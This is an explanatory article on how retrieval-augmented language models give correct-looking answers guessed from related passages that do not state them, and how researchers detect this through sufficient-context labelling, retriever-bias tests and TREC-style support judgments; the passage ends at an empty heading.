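# When retrieval-augmented models guess the answer from related passages that do not state it, and how to detect it

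## How a model can answer correctly from passages that do not state the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them as input when it answers a question. This lets the model answer from material outside its training data, such as a company's manuals or this morning's news, and lets the system show users a source for the answer. Chatbots and search engines that list links under their answers commonly work this way.

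A retrieval-augmented model can answer correctly even when its sources do not support the answer. The retrieved passages may be about the right person or place without stating the fact the user asked for, and the model may still guess that fact because the surrounding text makes it likely. When the likely answer is false, the model gives it with the same confidence and the same kind of source.

### From question to answer

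*FaithfulRAG* (2025) divides the process into two stages, retrieval and generation. *MUST-RAG* (2025), which describes a system for questions about music, gives the formulas for both. The part that does the fetching, the retriever, uses an embedding function $E$ to turn the question $q$ and each passage $p$ into a list of numbers, and it scores the passage by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

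$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(p)}{\|E(q)\|\,\|E(p)\|}$$

The retriever ranks the whole collection by this score and keeps the top $k$ passages, a tiny part of the collection. Together these form the context $c$. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$\Pr(\text{answer}) = p_\theta(x_1 \mid q,c)\cdot p_\theta(x_2 \mid q,c,x_1)\cdots p_\theta(x_n \mid q,c,x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

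Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the answer in order, and $\theta$ is the set of numerical values fixed during the model's training. Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the question, the passages and the tokens already written. Some systems use keyword search or a database query instead of embeddings, but the steps happen in the same order.

The formulas allow a model to guess the answer from related passages that do not state it. The similarity score is higher when a passage covers the same topic as the question, but no term in it measures whether the passage states the answer. The second formula contains $\theta$ as well as $c$, so what the model learned in training influences every answer.

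Retrieved text influences answers. AI Engineer's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a guide for software developers, describes a test from the 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues that introduced RAG. The test covered 82 leadership positions that changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The same model scored 70% and 68% with the document collection from the matching year, and much worse with the collection from the wrong year. Because the whole collection changed at once, the result does not identify which sentences the model used.

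### The Marlow Street library

In an invented example, someone asks a RAG system who designed the Marlow Street library. The retriever returns a biography of Ines Calder, an architect who designed most of the town's public buildings. The biography covers the town hall, the public baths and two schools but doesn't mention the library. The model answers "Calder".

Suppose that Calder did design the library. The answer is correct, and the biography appears under it as the source.

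In a second case, only one fact about the town is different: Calder's pupil, Jonas Pell, designed the library. The question and the biography are the same, word for word. A model with no other information about the library has no basis for a different answer, so it again answers "Calder", this time incorrectly. The user sees no difference between the two cases.

The guess is reasonable. If Calder designed 85 of the town's 100 public buildings, a system that always answers "Calder" is right 85 times. It is wrong on the other 15, where the user most needed a document that names the correct designer.

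### Why users take the source as support

People tend to treat a link as a sign that someone has looked up the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American users of AI tools for *When Should I Trust This?*, and one said that a link makes it seem as if "they actually went in and did research".

People trust AI answers more when they include links, even links that do not support the answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated AI-written search answers with and without reference links. The links increased trust by the same amount whether or not they were valid. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate the replies, which came with no citations, one or five. The software searched the web for citations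 only after the chatbot had written its answer, so even the valid ones had played no part in producing it. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random ones taken from other people's questions, although they trusted random citations less than valid ones.

So the two experiments gave different results on whether a bad citation counts against the system. One likely reason is that a random web address often looks off topic at a glance. The Calder biography would look on topic, since it is a real document about an architect from the right town.

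People rarely check the sources that AI answers cite. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked a citation on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) drew on the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. Users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, though 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. People report checking more often than this. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% reported verifying answers some of the time, but only 14 reported always doing so.

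The same team also found, in an experiment with 5,151 people, that source indicators had a small effect on how participants judged a chatbot. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. That kind of feedback does little to help users detect a lucky guess, because a user who learns that Calder did design the library has no reason left to open the biography.

### Three kinds of passage

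A retrieved passage can relate to the fact in three ways. The table uses invented passages for the version of the story in which Calder is the right answer.

| Kind of passage | Example | Contains "Calder"? | States who designed the library? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact | Council minutes: "Ines Calder drew the plans for the Marlow Street library." | Yes | Yes |
| Contains the answer's name only | The Calder biography | Yes | No |
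| Contains only things that go with the answer | A history of the town hall and the baths that names no architect | No | No |

The line in the council minutes is the *deciding sentence*, meaning the sentence or sentences that state the fact the question asks for. "Calder" is the *answer string*, the words of the correct answer wherever they appear. The biography and the town history are *nearby passages*, which deal with the question's topic or people but don't state the fact. The discussion from here on is about nearby passages, whether or not they contain the answer string.

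The biography prompts the answer "Calder" because the name is on every page. The town history can also prompt it, even when no retrieved passage contains the name, if the model's training text often mentioned the town hall and the baths together with their architect.

A search for the answer string identifies the second of these cases but misjudges the first. If it looks only for the name, it counts the Calder biography as containing the answer. Researchers often sort test questions by such a search. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), for example, reports separate results for questions where the retrieved text contains at least one reference answer.

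A *multi-hop question* requires combining two or more stated facts, such as "In what year was the architect of the Marlow Street library born?" The deciding set here is the sentence that names the architect and the sentence that gives the architect's year of birth. AI Engineer calls this type a bridge question, after the intermediate person or thing that links the two facts. HotpotQA, a set of test questions from 2018, contains many bridge questions, along with questions that compare two subjects. A model can easily take a shortcut on bridge questions. The Calder biography gives her year of birth, so a model that assumes she is the architect can copy the year without finding the sentence that names the architect. Because the year is in the source, this answer looks better supported than "Calder" did.

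### Reading and guessing from context

A RAG system can therefore reach a correct answer in two ways. In *reading*, the model produces the answer because the deciding sentence states it. In *guessing from context*, nearby text makes the answer likely and the model uses no deciding sentence. The model may have guessed even when the deciding sentence is among the passages. For example, if the retriever returns both the council minutes and the biography, the model may answer "Calder" based on either.

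A model may know the fact from training and not need a passage. The usual check for this is the *closed-book answer*, the model's answer to the question with no passages supplied. Models can get many answers right this way. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each need several short answers, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* reports that a baseline without passages recovered 30.9% of the reference answers, compared with 61.5% for the paper's own model with passages.

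*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly closed-book (without passages), about six points more than with retrieved passages. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" closed-book but said it had too little information when it had the passages. The researchers had told it to answer only from the context. The closed-book runs needed a different instruction, so the six-point gap is not a like-for-like comparison. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. This shows that an instruction can keep a model from falling back on memory. It is weaker evidence about guessing from context, because an off-topic passage offers nothing to guess from, unlike the Calder biography, which offers a great deal.

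A closed-book test does not separate reading from guessing either. A model that knows nothing about the town cannot name the architect in a closed-book test. Given the biography, it guesses "Calder" and is right. Because the score improved when the passage was added, a tester could easily conclude that the model read the answer there, even though the passage does not state it.

Accuracy alone leaves the question open for a simple reason. Set memory aside, let $r$ be the share of answers that the model reached by reading, and let $a_R$ and $a_G$ be the accuracy of reading and of guessing. The overall accuracy is then

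$$a = r\,a_R + (1-r)\,a_G$$

The tester observes only $a$. Suppose reading is right 95% of the time and guessing is right 85% of the time, as in the town where Calder designed 85 of 100 buildings. A system that never reads would then score only ten points below one that always reads, and a slightly better retriever or prompt could produce a gap that large. When guessing is as accurate as reading, $a$ carries no information about $r$. To find out more, the tester has to examine the passages, for example by checking whether they form *sufficient context*, meaning enough information for a definite answer, or change them, for example by removing the deciding sentence and asking the question again.

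### What the usual scores check

Two scores recur throughout this research. *Exact match* (EM) gives 1 if the model's answer has the same words as a reference answer, after software has evened out trivial differences such as capital letters, and 0 if not. *F1* gives credit for overlap. It combines precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

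$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "Ines Calder" and the model answers "Calder", exact match (EM) is 0. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is about 0.67. Neither score depends on the retrieved passages.

Many researchers now use a second language model as a judge, which handles differences in wording better. The judge may not see the passages either. In *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026), the judge received the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, and decided whether the generated answer was correct. On one of the three test sets, it also gave the system credit for declining questions that had no answer. This penalises some guesses, but a correct guess on an answerable question would still pass. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) lists "Correct but Unsupported" as a separate failure mode and recommends a separate check of whether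 the citations support the answer.

That advice has a long history. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began running question-answering contests in 1999, as part of its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Systems had to return a document with each answer, and human assessors judged the two together. NIST's *QA Judgments* states the rule for the 2000 round as "document must support answer". Strict scoring counted an unsupported answer as wrong, while lenient scoring counted it as correct. According to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, assessors accepted a supported answer even if the document was mistaken.

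By 2004, only the strict reading counted towards the main score for short factual questions. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, by Voorhees, describes how two assessors judged each response independently and a third person settled disagreements. They labelled a response "not supported" when it contained a right answer but the document did not support it, and accuracy was the share of questions with an exact and supported answer. *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, by Voorhees and Dang, reports the same rule. Under this rule, answering "Calder" and attaching the biography gets no credit, even for the town where Calder did design the library.

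The assessors could see the answer and the document, but not how the system had chosen the answer. A team at Korea University built one entry in the 2000 contest to guess from context. According to its abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2000), the system was based on the hypothesis that words similar in meaning to the question, and close to the question's own words in the text, are likely to be the answer. The system got full credit whenever a word chosen this way was right and the document also happened to state the fact.

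## Where the guess comes from: learned associations in the model and in the retriever

When a model answers "Calder" from a biography that never mentions the library, it may have stored the fact in training, or it may be able to recall the fact only when the right text is in its prompt. It may also rely on a general regularity, for example, that towns tend to rehire their architects, or pick the most prominent name of the right type in the passage. The retriever usually contains a language model too, so similar associations affect which passages it retrieves.

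### Facts the model already holds

Whether a model states a fact it has memorized depends partly on its instructions. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a test that replaced the facts six models needed with a notice that no facts were available. The models scored an F1 of 0.035 under a strict prompt, which limited answers to the supplied facts, and 0.299 on the same questions under a permissive prompt. They could evidently answer a fair number of the questions from memory, and the strict wording suppressed nearly all of those answers. Like off-topic passages, though, an empty context gives a model nothing to guess from.

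Some associations are too weak to produce an answer on their own. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), small models almost never wrote the correct name when asked for some kinds of fact, such as a book's author or a company's founder. Yet for every model and every kind of fact, the models gave the correct name a higher probability than a random wrong one at least half the time. Chance alone would give half, so the lowest scores are not evidence of an association. Where a model does favor the correct name more often than chance, a passage on the right topic might need to add very little for the model to produce it.

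### Facts that a passage brings back

A model that fails a question closed-book can sometimes answer it correctly from memory after receiving a passage that does not contain the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this could happen by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the word before the answer and had it either continue the text or answer a question placed after it.

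One text, about the Scottish band Love and Money, gives the year and city in which the band formed, names three founders who had played in Friends Again, and breaks off at "along with bassist". It does not contain the answer, Bobby Paterson, so it is a nearby passage.

With such texts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models produced 95–98% of the facts. Without the texts, and without a reasoning step before the answer, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model produced it in response to either of two prompts, but it counted as recalled only if the model could answer four questions about it, including two reversed questions that gave the answer and asked for the subject. Even on the forward questions alone, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored.

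The gap was wider for obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited. A closed-book test is therefore most likely to miss something the model has stored when the subject is obscure, which is also when people most need retrieval.

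A model could complete a text correctly by guessing. The researchers tried to limit this by selecting answers that the text did not give away and by switching off reasoning. These precautions are convincing when the answer is a bassist's name, but would be much less so when it is the architect of one more building in a small town. The prompts were also the exact sentences that the models had probably seen in training, so a different article about the band might not prompt recall as well.

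A much smaller prompt can also elicit an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the closed-book errors on answers of two or more tokens. The result is only an analogy for retrieval, because the cue is part of the answer. The researchers point out that anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess "Paris" without knowing the fact.

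To separate knowledge from that kind of hint, the experiment paired questions that called for the same type of answer. Four models answered each question once starting from the correct first token and once from the first token of the paired question's answer. When a model had rated the two tokens about equally likely beforehand, it continued the correct one more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, so the models had some knowledge of the right answer. But the wrong token changed the model's answer at least as often as the correct one did, on 63–89% of questions compared with 60–83%. The experiment supplied no passages. If passages work in a similar way, a biography of the wrong architect could displace an answer about as easily as a biography of the right one.

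### Regularities and prominent names

A model can also give a consistent answer about someone who does not exist. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) tested three older models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, on unfinished sentences about people with invented names. A Korean-sounding name made South Korea a likely completion for the person's citizenship. The words "was born in" can make London a likely completion whoever the sentence is about, because the phrase and the city often appear together in training text.

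The researchers called a completion confident if it ranked among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the sentence. They collected thousands of confident completions for each model, all about people for whom no fact existed. Consistency across rewordings is therefore poor evidence that a model knows something. They also examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts. A cue of this sort was a likely explanation for 510 of them.

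Present models are far stronger, but the regularities are real, and a better model presumably learns them better. For example, people are often born where their family lived. If a passage says that a painter's parents kept a bakery in Leeds, "Leeds" is a sensible guess for the painter's birthplace, although the passage doesn't state it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem in software that extracts facts from sentences. A model may report that someone lives in Switzerland when the sentence mentions Switzerland but doesn't say where the person lives, because the country and statements about residence often occur together in training text.

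A model can guess the answer from the most prominent name in the passage, even if it has learned nothing relevant about the subject. The question "Who designed the library?" calls for a person's name. The biography may also name the mayor who opened the baths, but "Calder" appears far more often, and it appears close to words like "designed" and "architect".

### How far a biography can move the answer

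A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. Suppose fifty architects worked in the region and nothing yet distinguishes them. The probability that Calder designed the library is then 1/50, or 2%.

The biography then states that Calder designed the town hall, the baths and two schools. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she designed all four if she also designed the library, and a 0.2% chance if someone else designed it. The biography does not mention the library, which is some evidence that she did not design it. Suppose the biography would omit the library half the time if she had designed it, and always if she had not.

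Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each piece of evidence. With $C$ for "Calder designed the library" and $B$ for the biography:

$$\frac{P(C\mid B)}{P(\text{not }C\mid B)}=\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{0.30}{0.002}\times\frac{0.5}{1}\approx 1.53$$

Odds of 1.53 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 60%. Calder has gone from one candidate among fifty to the clear favourite, although no sentence connects her with the library. The other 49 architects share the remaining 40%, or about 0.8% each. A system that always names the favourite will answer "Calder" and be wrong in about four out of ten such towns.

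A deciding sentence is much stronger evidence. Suppose the council minutes list Jonas Pell as the designer, and the chance of their listing him by mistake if he had not designed the library is one in a thousand. The probability that he designed it then rises from 0.8% to about 89%, and the biography hardly matters.

Training adjusts a language model to give high probability to whatever word usually comes next, which favours output consistent with this sort of weighing, even though the model does not work through these steps.

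### Names that occur together in training text

Much of what a model associates with a name depends on how often other names appear near it in its training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

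They called these documents "relevant", but when they read a sample of 300, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had some useful information, and the remaining 40% had none. So the count that tracked accuracy was largely a count of documents in which the names appeared together.

To test cause and effect, the same team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection, then trained it again after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where there had been many such documents and barely changed where there had been few. This is good evidence that the documents mattered, but it doesn't show which sentences in them mattered, because the deletion removed both statements of the fact and passages that merely mentioned both names.

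A model that learns from co-occurrence can link two names for the wrong reason. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, encountered this problem while building a system that decides when to search. After the model writes a sentence, the system picks out the pairs of names that the sentence connects and looks for each pair in a training collection of about four trillion tokens. If two names never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, the system searches for documents and rewrites the sentence. In one example, the model gave a film director's mother as "Anna Żuławski". The system caught the error because that name and the director's never occurred together in the collection.

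To see what the check missed, the researchers took 200 wrong answers by a 7-billion-parameter model from each of two sets of multi-hop questions and had a stronger model mark the false sentences. On HotpotQA, the check missed 88 of 183 false sentences, and in 60 of those 88 (68%) the names did occur together but in a different relation. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it missed 107 of 202, and 63 of those 107 (59%) were of this kind. On both sets, roughly a third of all the false sentences joined two names that do appear together. Similarly, in the Calder case, the architect is associated with the town but did not design this particular building. The sample contained only wrong answers, so these figures do not show how often a familiar pair causes a model to answer wrongly.

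Searching the collection for the whole claim, including the words for the relation, caught 81% of false sentences on HotpotQA and 77% on 2WikiMultihopQA, up from about half. It also made the system search 39–51% more often, partly because a true fact can be worded in many ways and the software looked for only one.

### A retriever that searches for the answer it expects

Retrievers can make the same kind of mistake. They usually score passages for similarity using a language model with further training for search. This model may therefore associate the question with a particular answer before it compares any passages. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested whether this association makes retrievers favour passages that contain the expected answer.

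They started from simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer. In one example the question is "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?" and the answer is India. They drew another possible answer at random from those that occur with the same relation, in this case Bulgaria. Then they measured the retriever's expectation. They gave its underlying model the unfinished sentence "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" and compared the probabilities of the two countries:

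$$x=\log p(\text{India})-\log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

A positive $x$ means that the model favours India. The researchers kept only such cases and drew 1,000 at random for each retriever.

The retriever then scored pairs of one-sentence passages against the question. In the plain comparison, both sentences were about citizenship, one naming India and the other Bulgaria. In the conflict test, the sentences were "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" and "Mukul Roy died in India". Only the Bulgaria sentence addresses the question. It is false, but the retriever's job is to find passages that address the question, and a system's documents may well contradict what a model learned in training. A retriever that always prioritized the relation in the question would never prefer the sentence about Roy's death.

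The table shows how often each of the eight retrievers preferred the passage with the expected answer. The last column covers the half of the cases with the largest $x$.

| Retriever | Both passages on the right relation | Expected answer, wrong relation | The same, strongest expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% | 41.0% |
| Spider | 66.9% | 40.6% | 49.0% |
| Spider-NQ | 75.0% | 42.5% | 52.0% |
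| Spider-Trivia | 75.5% | 39.8% | 50.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% | 44.6% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest of the eight, preferred the wrong relation in almost two-thirds of cases. The researchers expect the bias to grow as the underlying models learn more. The table only partly supports this, since E5-large is much smaller than Qwen3-Embedding-4B but did worse in the conflict test.

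The expected answer explains only part of the 65%, because a retriever that is bad at telling relations apart would also choose the wrong sentence some of the time. The preference grew with $x$ for every retriever, which is better evidence of the bias. In the conflict test, this correlation was modest, between 0.13 and 0.30, so $x$ accounts for at most about 9% of the variation in the scores.

Results also varied widely between relations. Qwen3-Embedding-8B preferred the wrong relation in 97.7% of questions about which country something belongs to, 41.1% of those about a place of birth, and none of those about diplomatic relations. For the country questions, the competing sentence might say that an organisation has its headquarters in France, which doesn't state which country the organisation belongs to but makes "France" a very good guess. So the retriever did worst on a relation where the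 misleading passage nearly implies the answer, and such passages also lead language models to guess.

Because template sentences are much tidier than real documents, the researchers also searched a natural collection of text, using questions with several correct answers. All eight retrievers tended to rank evidence for answers their underlying model favoured above evidence for equally correct answers it did not favour. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that retrievers may also rank short passages, early mentions and literal word matches above factual evidence, which can push the deciding sentence down the ranking.

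In the library example, a retriever whose training text linked the town's buildings with Calder would tend to rank her biography higher and minutes that name Pell lower. The language model that receives the biography probably has the same association. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts tended to have many relevant documents in each of five large text collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections. A retriever and a language model from different companies may therefore favour the same wrong architect, in which case the retriever gives little protection against the language model's guess.

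Such a retriever also changes what it means when no document is found. Suppose the collection contains a document that names the library's designer, and the retriever finds it 80% of the time if it names Calder but only 40% of the time if it names someone else. Failing to find it is then evidence against Calder, because the retriever would miss it 20% of the time if it named her and 60% of the time if it named someone else. This cuts the odds that she is the designer from 1.53 to 0.51, and the probability from 60% to about 34%. She is still the most likely single candidate, so a system that gives the most likely name would still answer "Calder", with a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

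None of these experiments measures how often a complete system guesses. Avigad and colleagues had retrievers choose between two sentences. A real system passes the top five or ten passages to the language model, so the deciding sentence may be among them even when a misleading passage ranks first. They also kept only cases in which the retriever's model already favoured the expected answer. Calderon and colleagues chose the texts themselves and did not use a retriever. The rate for a whole system depends on how often the deciding sentence is missing, how often the remaining passages make one answer likely, and how often the model then answers instead of declining. Multiplying figures from separate experiments would not give that rate, because the retriever and the language model tend to go wrong on the same questions.

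## Sorting real answers by whether the passages were sufficient

The least intrusive way to look for unsupported answers is to sort a RAG system's output without changing the system. A tester runs the system on a set of questions, labels each set of retrieved passages as sufficient or insufficient, and counts the correct, wrong and declined answers in each group. A correct answer in the insufficient group is unsupported by the passages, like "Calder" when the biography is the only source.

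With $I$ for "the passages were insufficient", the share of correct answers that lack support is

$$u=\frac{P(I)\times P(\text{correct}\mid I)}{P(\text{correct})}$$

This share can be large and can differ between equally accurate systems. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and counted retrieval as successful only if it returned every document listed as relevant. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, all three models got about 24% of questions right with the same retriever. When the relevant document was missing, Apertus 8B declined to answer 4% of the time and Qwen3.5 9B declined 51%. Calculated from their figures, $u$ is about 42% for Apertus and 34% for Qwen. On the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA, $u$ was between 65% and 71% for all three models, so most correct answers came when retrieval had missed at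 least one of the two documents the question was built from.

### What counts as sufficient

These counts are only as good as the labels. A list of relevant documents is a crude test, because an unlisted document may state the same fact. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a definition that depends only on the question $Q$ and the passages $C$:

$$(Q,C)\text{ is sufficient}\iff\text{there is an }A'\text{ that is a plausible answer to }Q\text{ given }C$$

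"Plausible" means that $A'$ is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, whether or not it is true. The older test, entailment, checks whether the passages support a known reference answer $A$ to $Q$. Passages that entail the reference answer are always sufficient, but passages can be sufficient without entailing it. For example, if the council minutes name Pell by mistake and the reference answer is Calder, the minutes are sufficient but do not entail "Calder". Because the definition of sufficiency needs no reference answer, a running system can apply it to a question that nobody has answered yet.

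Passages can be sufficient even if the model must combine up to four stated facts, but not if it must supply a missing connection. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient to establish Bob's birthplace, but it becomes sufficient if the passages add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Contradictory or inconclusive passages are also insufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the web error its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but insufficient, because it does not name the laboratory.

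The definition leaves some room for inference. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Joren and colleagues count it as sufficient when combined with a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille, which makes France "almost certain" even though the text never states it. This case differs from the Calder biography only in degree, so careful people could disagree about cases in between.

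### A model as the rater

The researchers used a language model to label thousands of cases. They first labelled 115 examples by hand, each a question with its passages, and chose hard cases in which insufficient passages often mentioned the person or thing in the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label 93% of the time. A search for the answer string agreed 81% of the time and an entailment model 83%, although both were given the reference answer. With only 115 cases, Gemini's true accuracy could plausibly be from 87% to 96%.

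A weaker rater can do much worse. When von Däniken and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge retrieval on HotpotQA, it labelled 77% of the successful retrievals "sufficient", but also 17–19% of the failed ones. With one retriever, the true success rate was only 15% and the judge's estimate was 26%. Because failures were so common, more than half of the "sufficient" labels were wrong. Some of these apparent errors may have been passages that answered the question but were not on the benchmark's list of supporting passages.

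### Results for four models from 2024

Joren and colleagues then sorted the answers of four models on three datasets. FreshQA questions are about facts that change over time, and their passages come from hand-picked web pages. The rater found the passages sufficient for 77% of questions. MuSiQue questions combine two to four facts, and each comes with 20 passages, which were sufficient for 45% of questions. For HotpotQA, the researchers retrieved five passages per question, which were sufficient for about 44% of questions. They prompted the models to answer only from the search results.

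The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with sufficient and then with insufficient passages.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

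According to the paper, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Gemma, the smallest model, did far worse except on HotpotQA.

Supplying passages also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is welcome because the passages often contained the answer, but the rest is worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. However, the 10.2% covers all the questions, while the 66.1% covers only those for which retrieval fell short, which may have been harder to begin with.

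All four models are now several generations old, so these rates should not be applied to current systems. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 questions built from Wikipedia sentences and the documents they cite. Models that reason before answering were more reliable when retrieval returned the wrong documents.

### Why an answer can be right without support

Joren and colleagues read correct answers that models gave when the passages were insufficient. They found eight types but did not count how common each was. The right-hand column below adds the most likely explanation for each type.

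| Type | How the answer comes out right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | Half of all random answers are correct | Chance |
| Limited choice | The question names the options, such as two bands | Chance |
| Multi-hop, fragment | The model infers a missing link | Guessing from context |
| Multi-hop, partial | The passages give one fact and the model knows the other | Memory combined with a passage |
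| Too many hops | The answer follows from comparing many lists | Reading that the definition excludes |
| Ambiguous question | The model picks the intended meaning | Guessing or chance |
| Rater error | The label for the passages or the answer is wrong | Mistake in measurement |
| Correct closed-book | The model knew the answer already | Memory |

The example of a fragment is a question about who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages describe this as a video game and mention that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons. They don't state that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, so the model has to assume it. The title makes this assumption very safe, much safer than assuming that Calder designed one more building, but in both cases the model assumes something the passages don't state.

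### What closed-book knowledge leaves unexplained

The researchers believe that closed-book knowledge explains most of the 35–62%. Yet they report that many correct answers remain after removing the questions a model could answer closed-book, and they note that Ori Yoran and colleagues found the same in 2024. They don't say how many remain.

Guessing from context would appear in the remaining cases, where the model failed without the passages and succeeded with them, even though they didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Either the passages helped in some other way or the model was lucky.

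In published results, GPT-4o answered 48.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly closed-book. When given passages, it correctly answered 59.5% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. If its closed-book rate on those questions was also 48.0%, then as a rough minimum, it answered 11.5% of them correctly only when it had the passages.

*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) provides figures for a similar calculation, but without removing closed-book successes. The best system answered 42 of 59 questions about medical guidelines correctly, but its retriever had found the answer for only 34, so at least eight correct answers lacked support. The paper counts 20 "lucky guesses", or 33.9%, but this includes any answer that a judging model scored as close to the passages when the passages did not contain the reference answer. The two categories meant to hold successful answers together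 contain 49, seven more than the system got right.

For Gemini on FreshQA, the closed-book test removes nothing. The model declined every question when it had no passages, so all of its correct answers with insufficient passages remain, 42 out of 102. It probably didn't guess all 42, because the test misses answers that a model remembers but gives only when it has passages. A model may decline a question about current facts because its knowledge could be out of date, and then answer from memory once a passage seems to confirm it. A passage can also help a model recall a stored fact, as in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues.

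**Chance** accounts for some of the remainder. A model that answers yes/no questions at random will be wrong closed-book and then right with passages a quarter of the time. This kind of luck is negligible for questions that ask for a name. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports an experiment in which only chance could make an unsupported answer right. Each prompt fitted two hidden situations, one in which a given answer was correct and one in which it was wrong. Of the models' 21 unsupported answers, 11 were right. Real questions are rarely so balanced, and guesses on them are right more often.

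Rater error affects the remainder more than the headline figure. Of the 115 hand-labelled cases, the rater labelled about 53 insufficient, but about four of those were sufficient. If a model answers 85% of such misclassified cases correctly, they add about six percentage points to its score with insufficient passages. That is small compared with 35–62%, but about half of the 11.5-point minimum for GPT-4o. On cases that people had labelled insufficient, models answered only 8–23% correctly. Those questions were different and deliberately difficult, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to rater error, but the result is a reason to treat the higher figures with caution.

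**Missed evidence** can make an answer drawn from the passages look like a guess. One question asks how many cyclists have won three particular races in the same year. A model could work out the answer by comparing lists of winners in the passages, although this takes more than four steps. In a long set of passages, a rater may also overlook a sentence that the model used.

### Deciding when to answer

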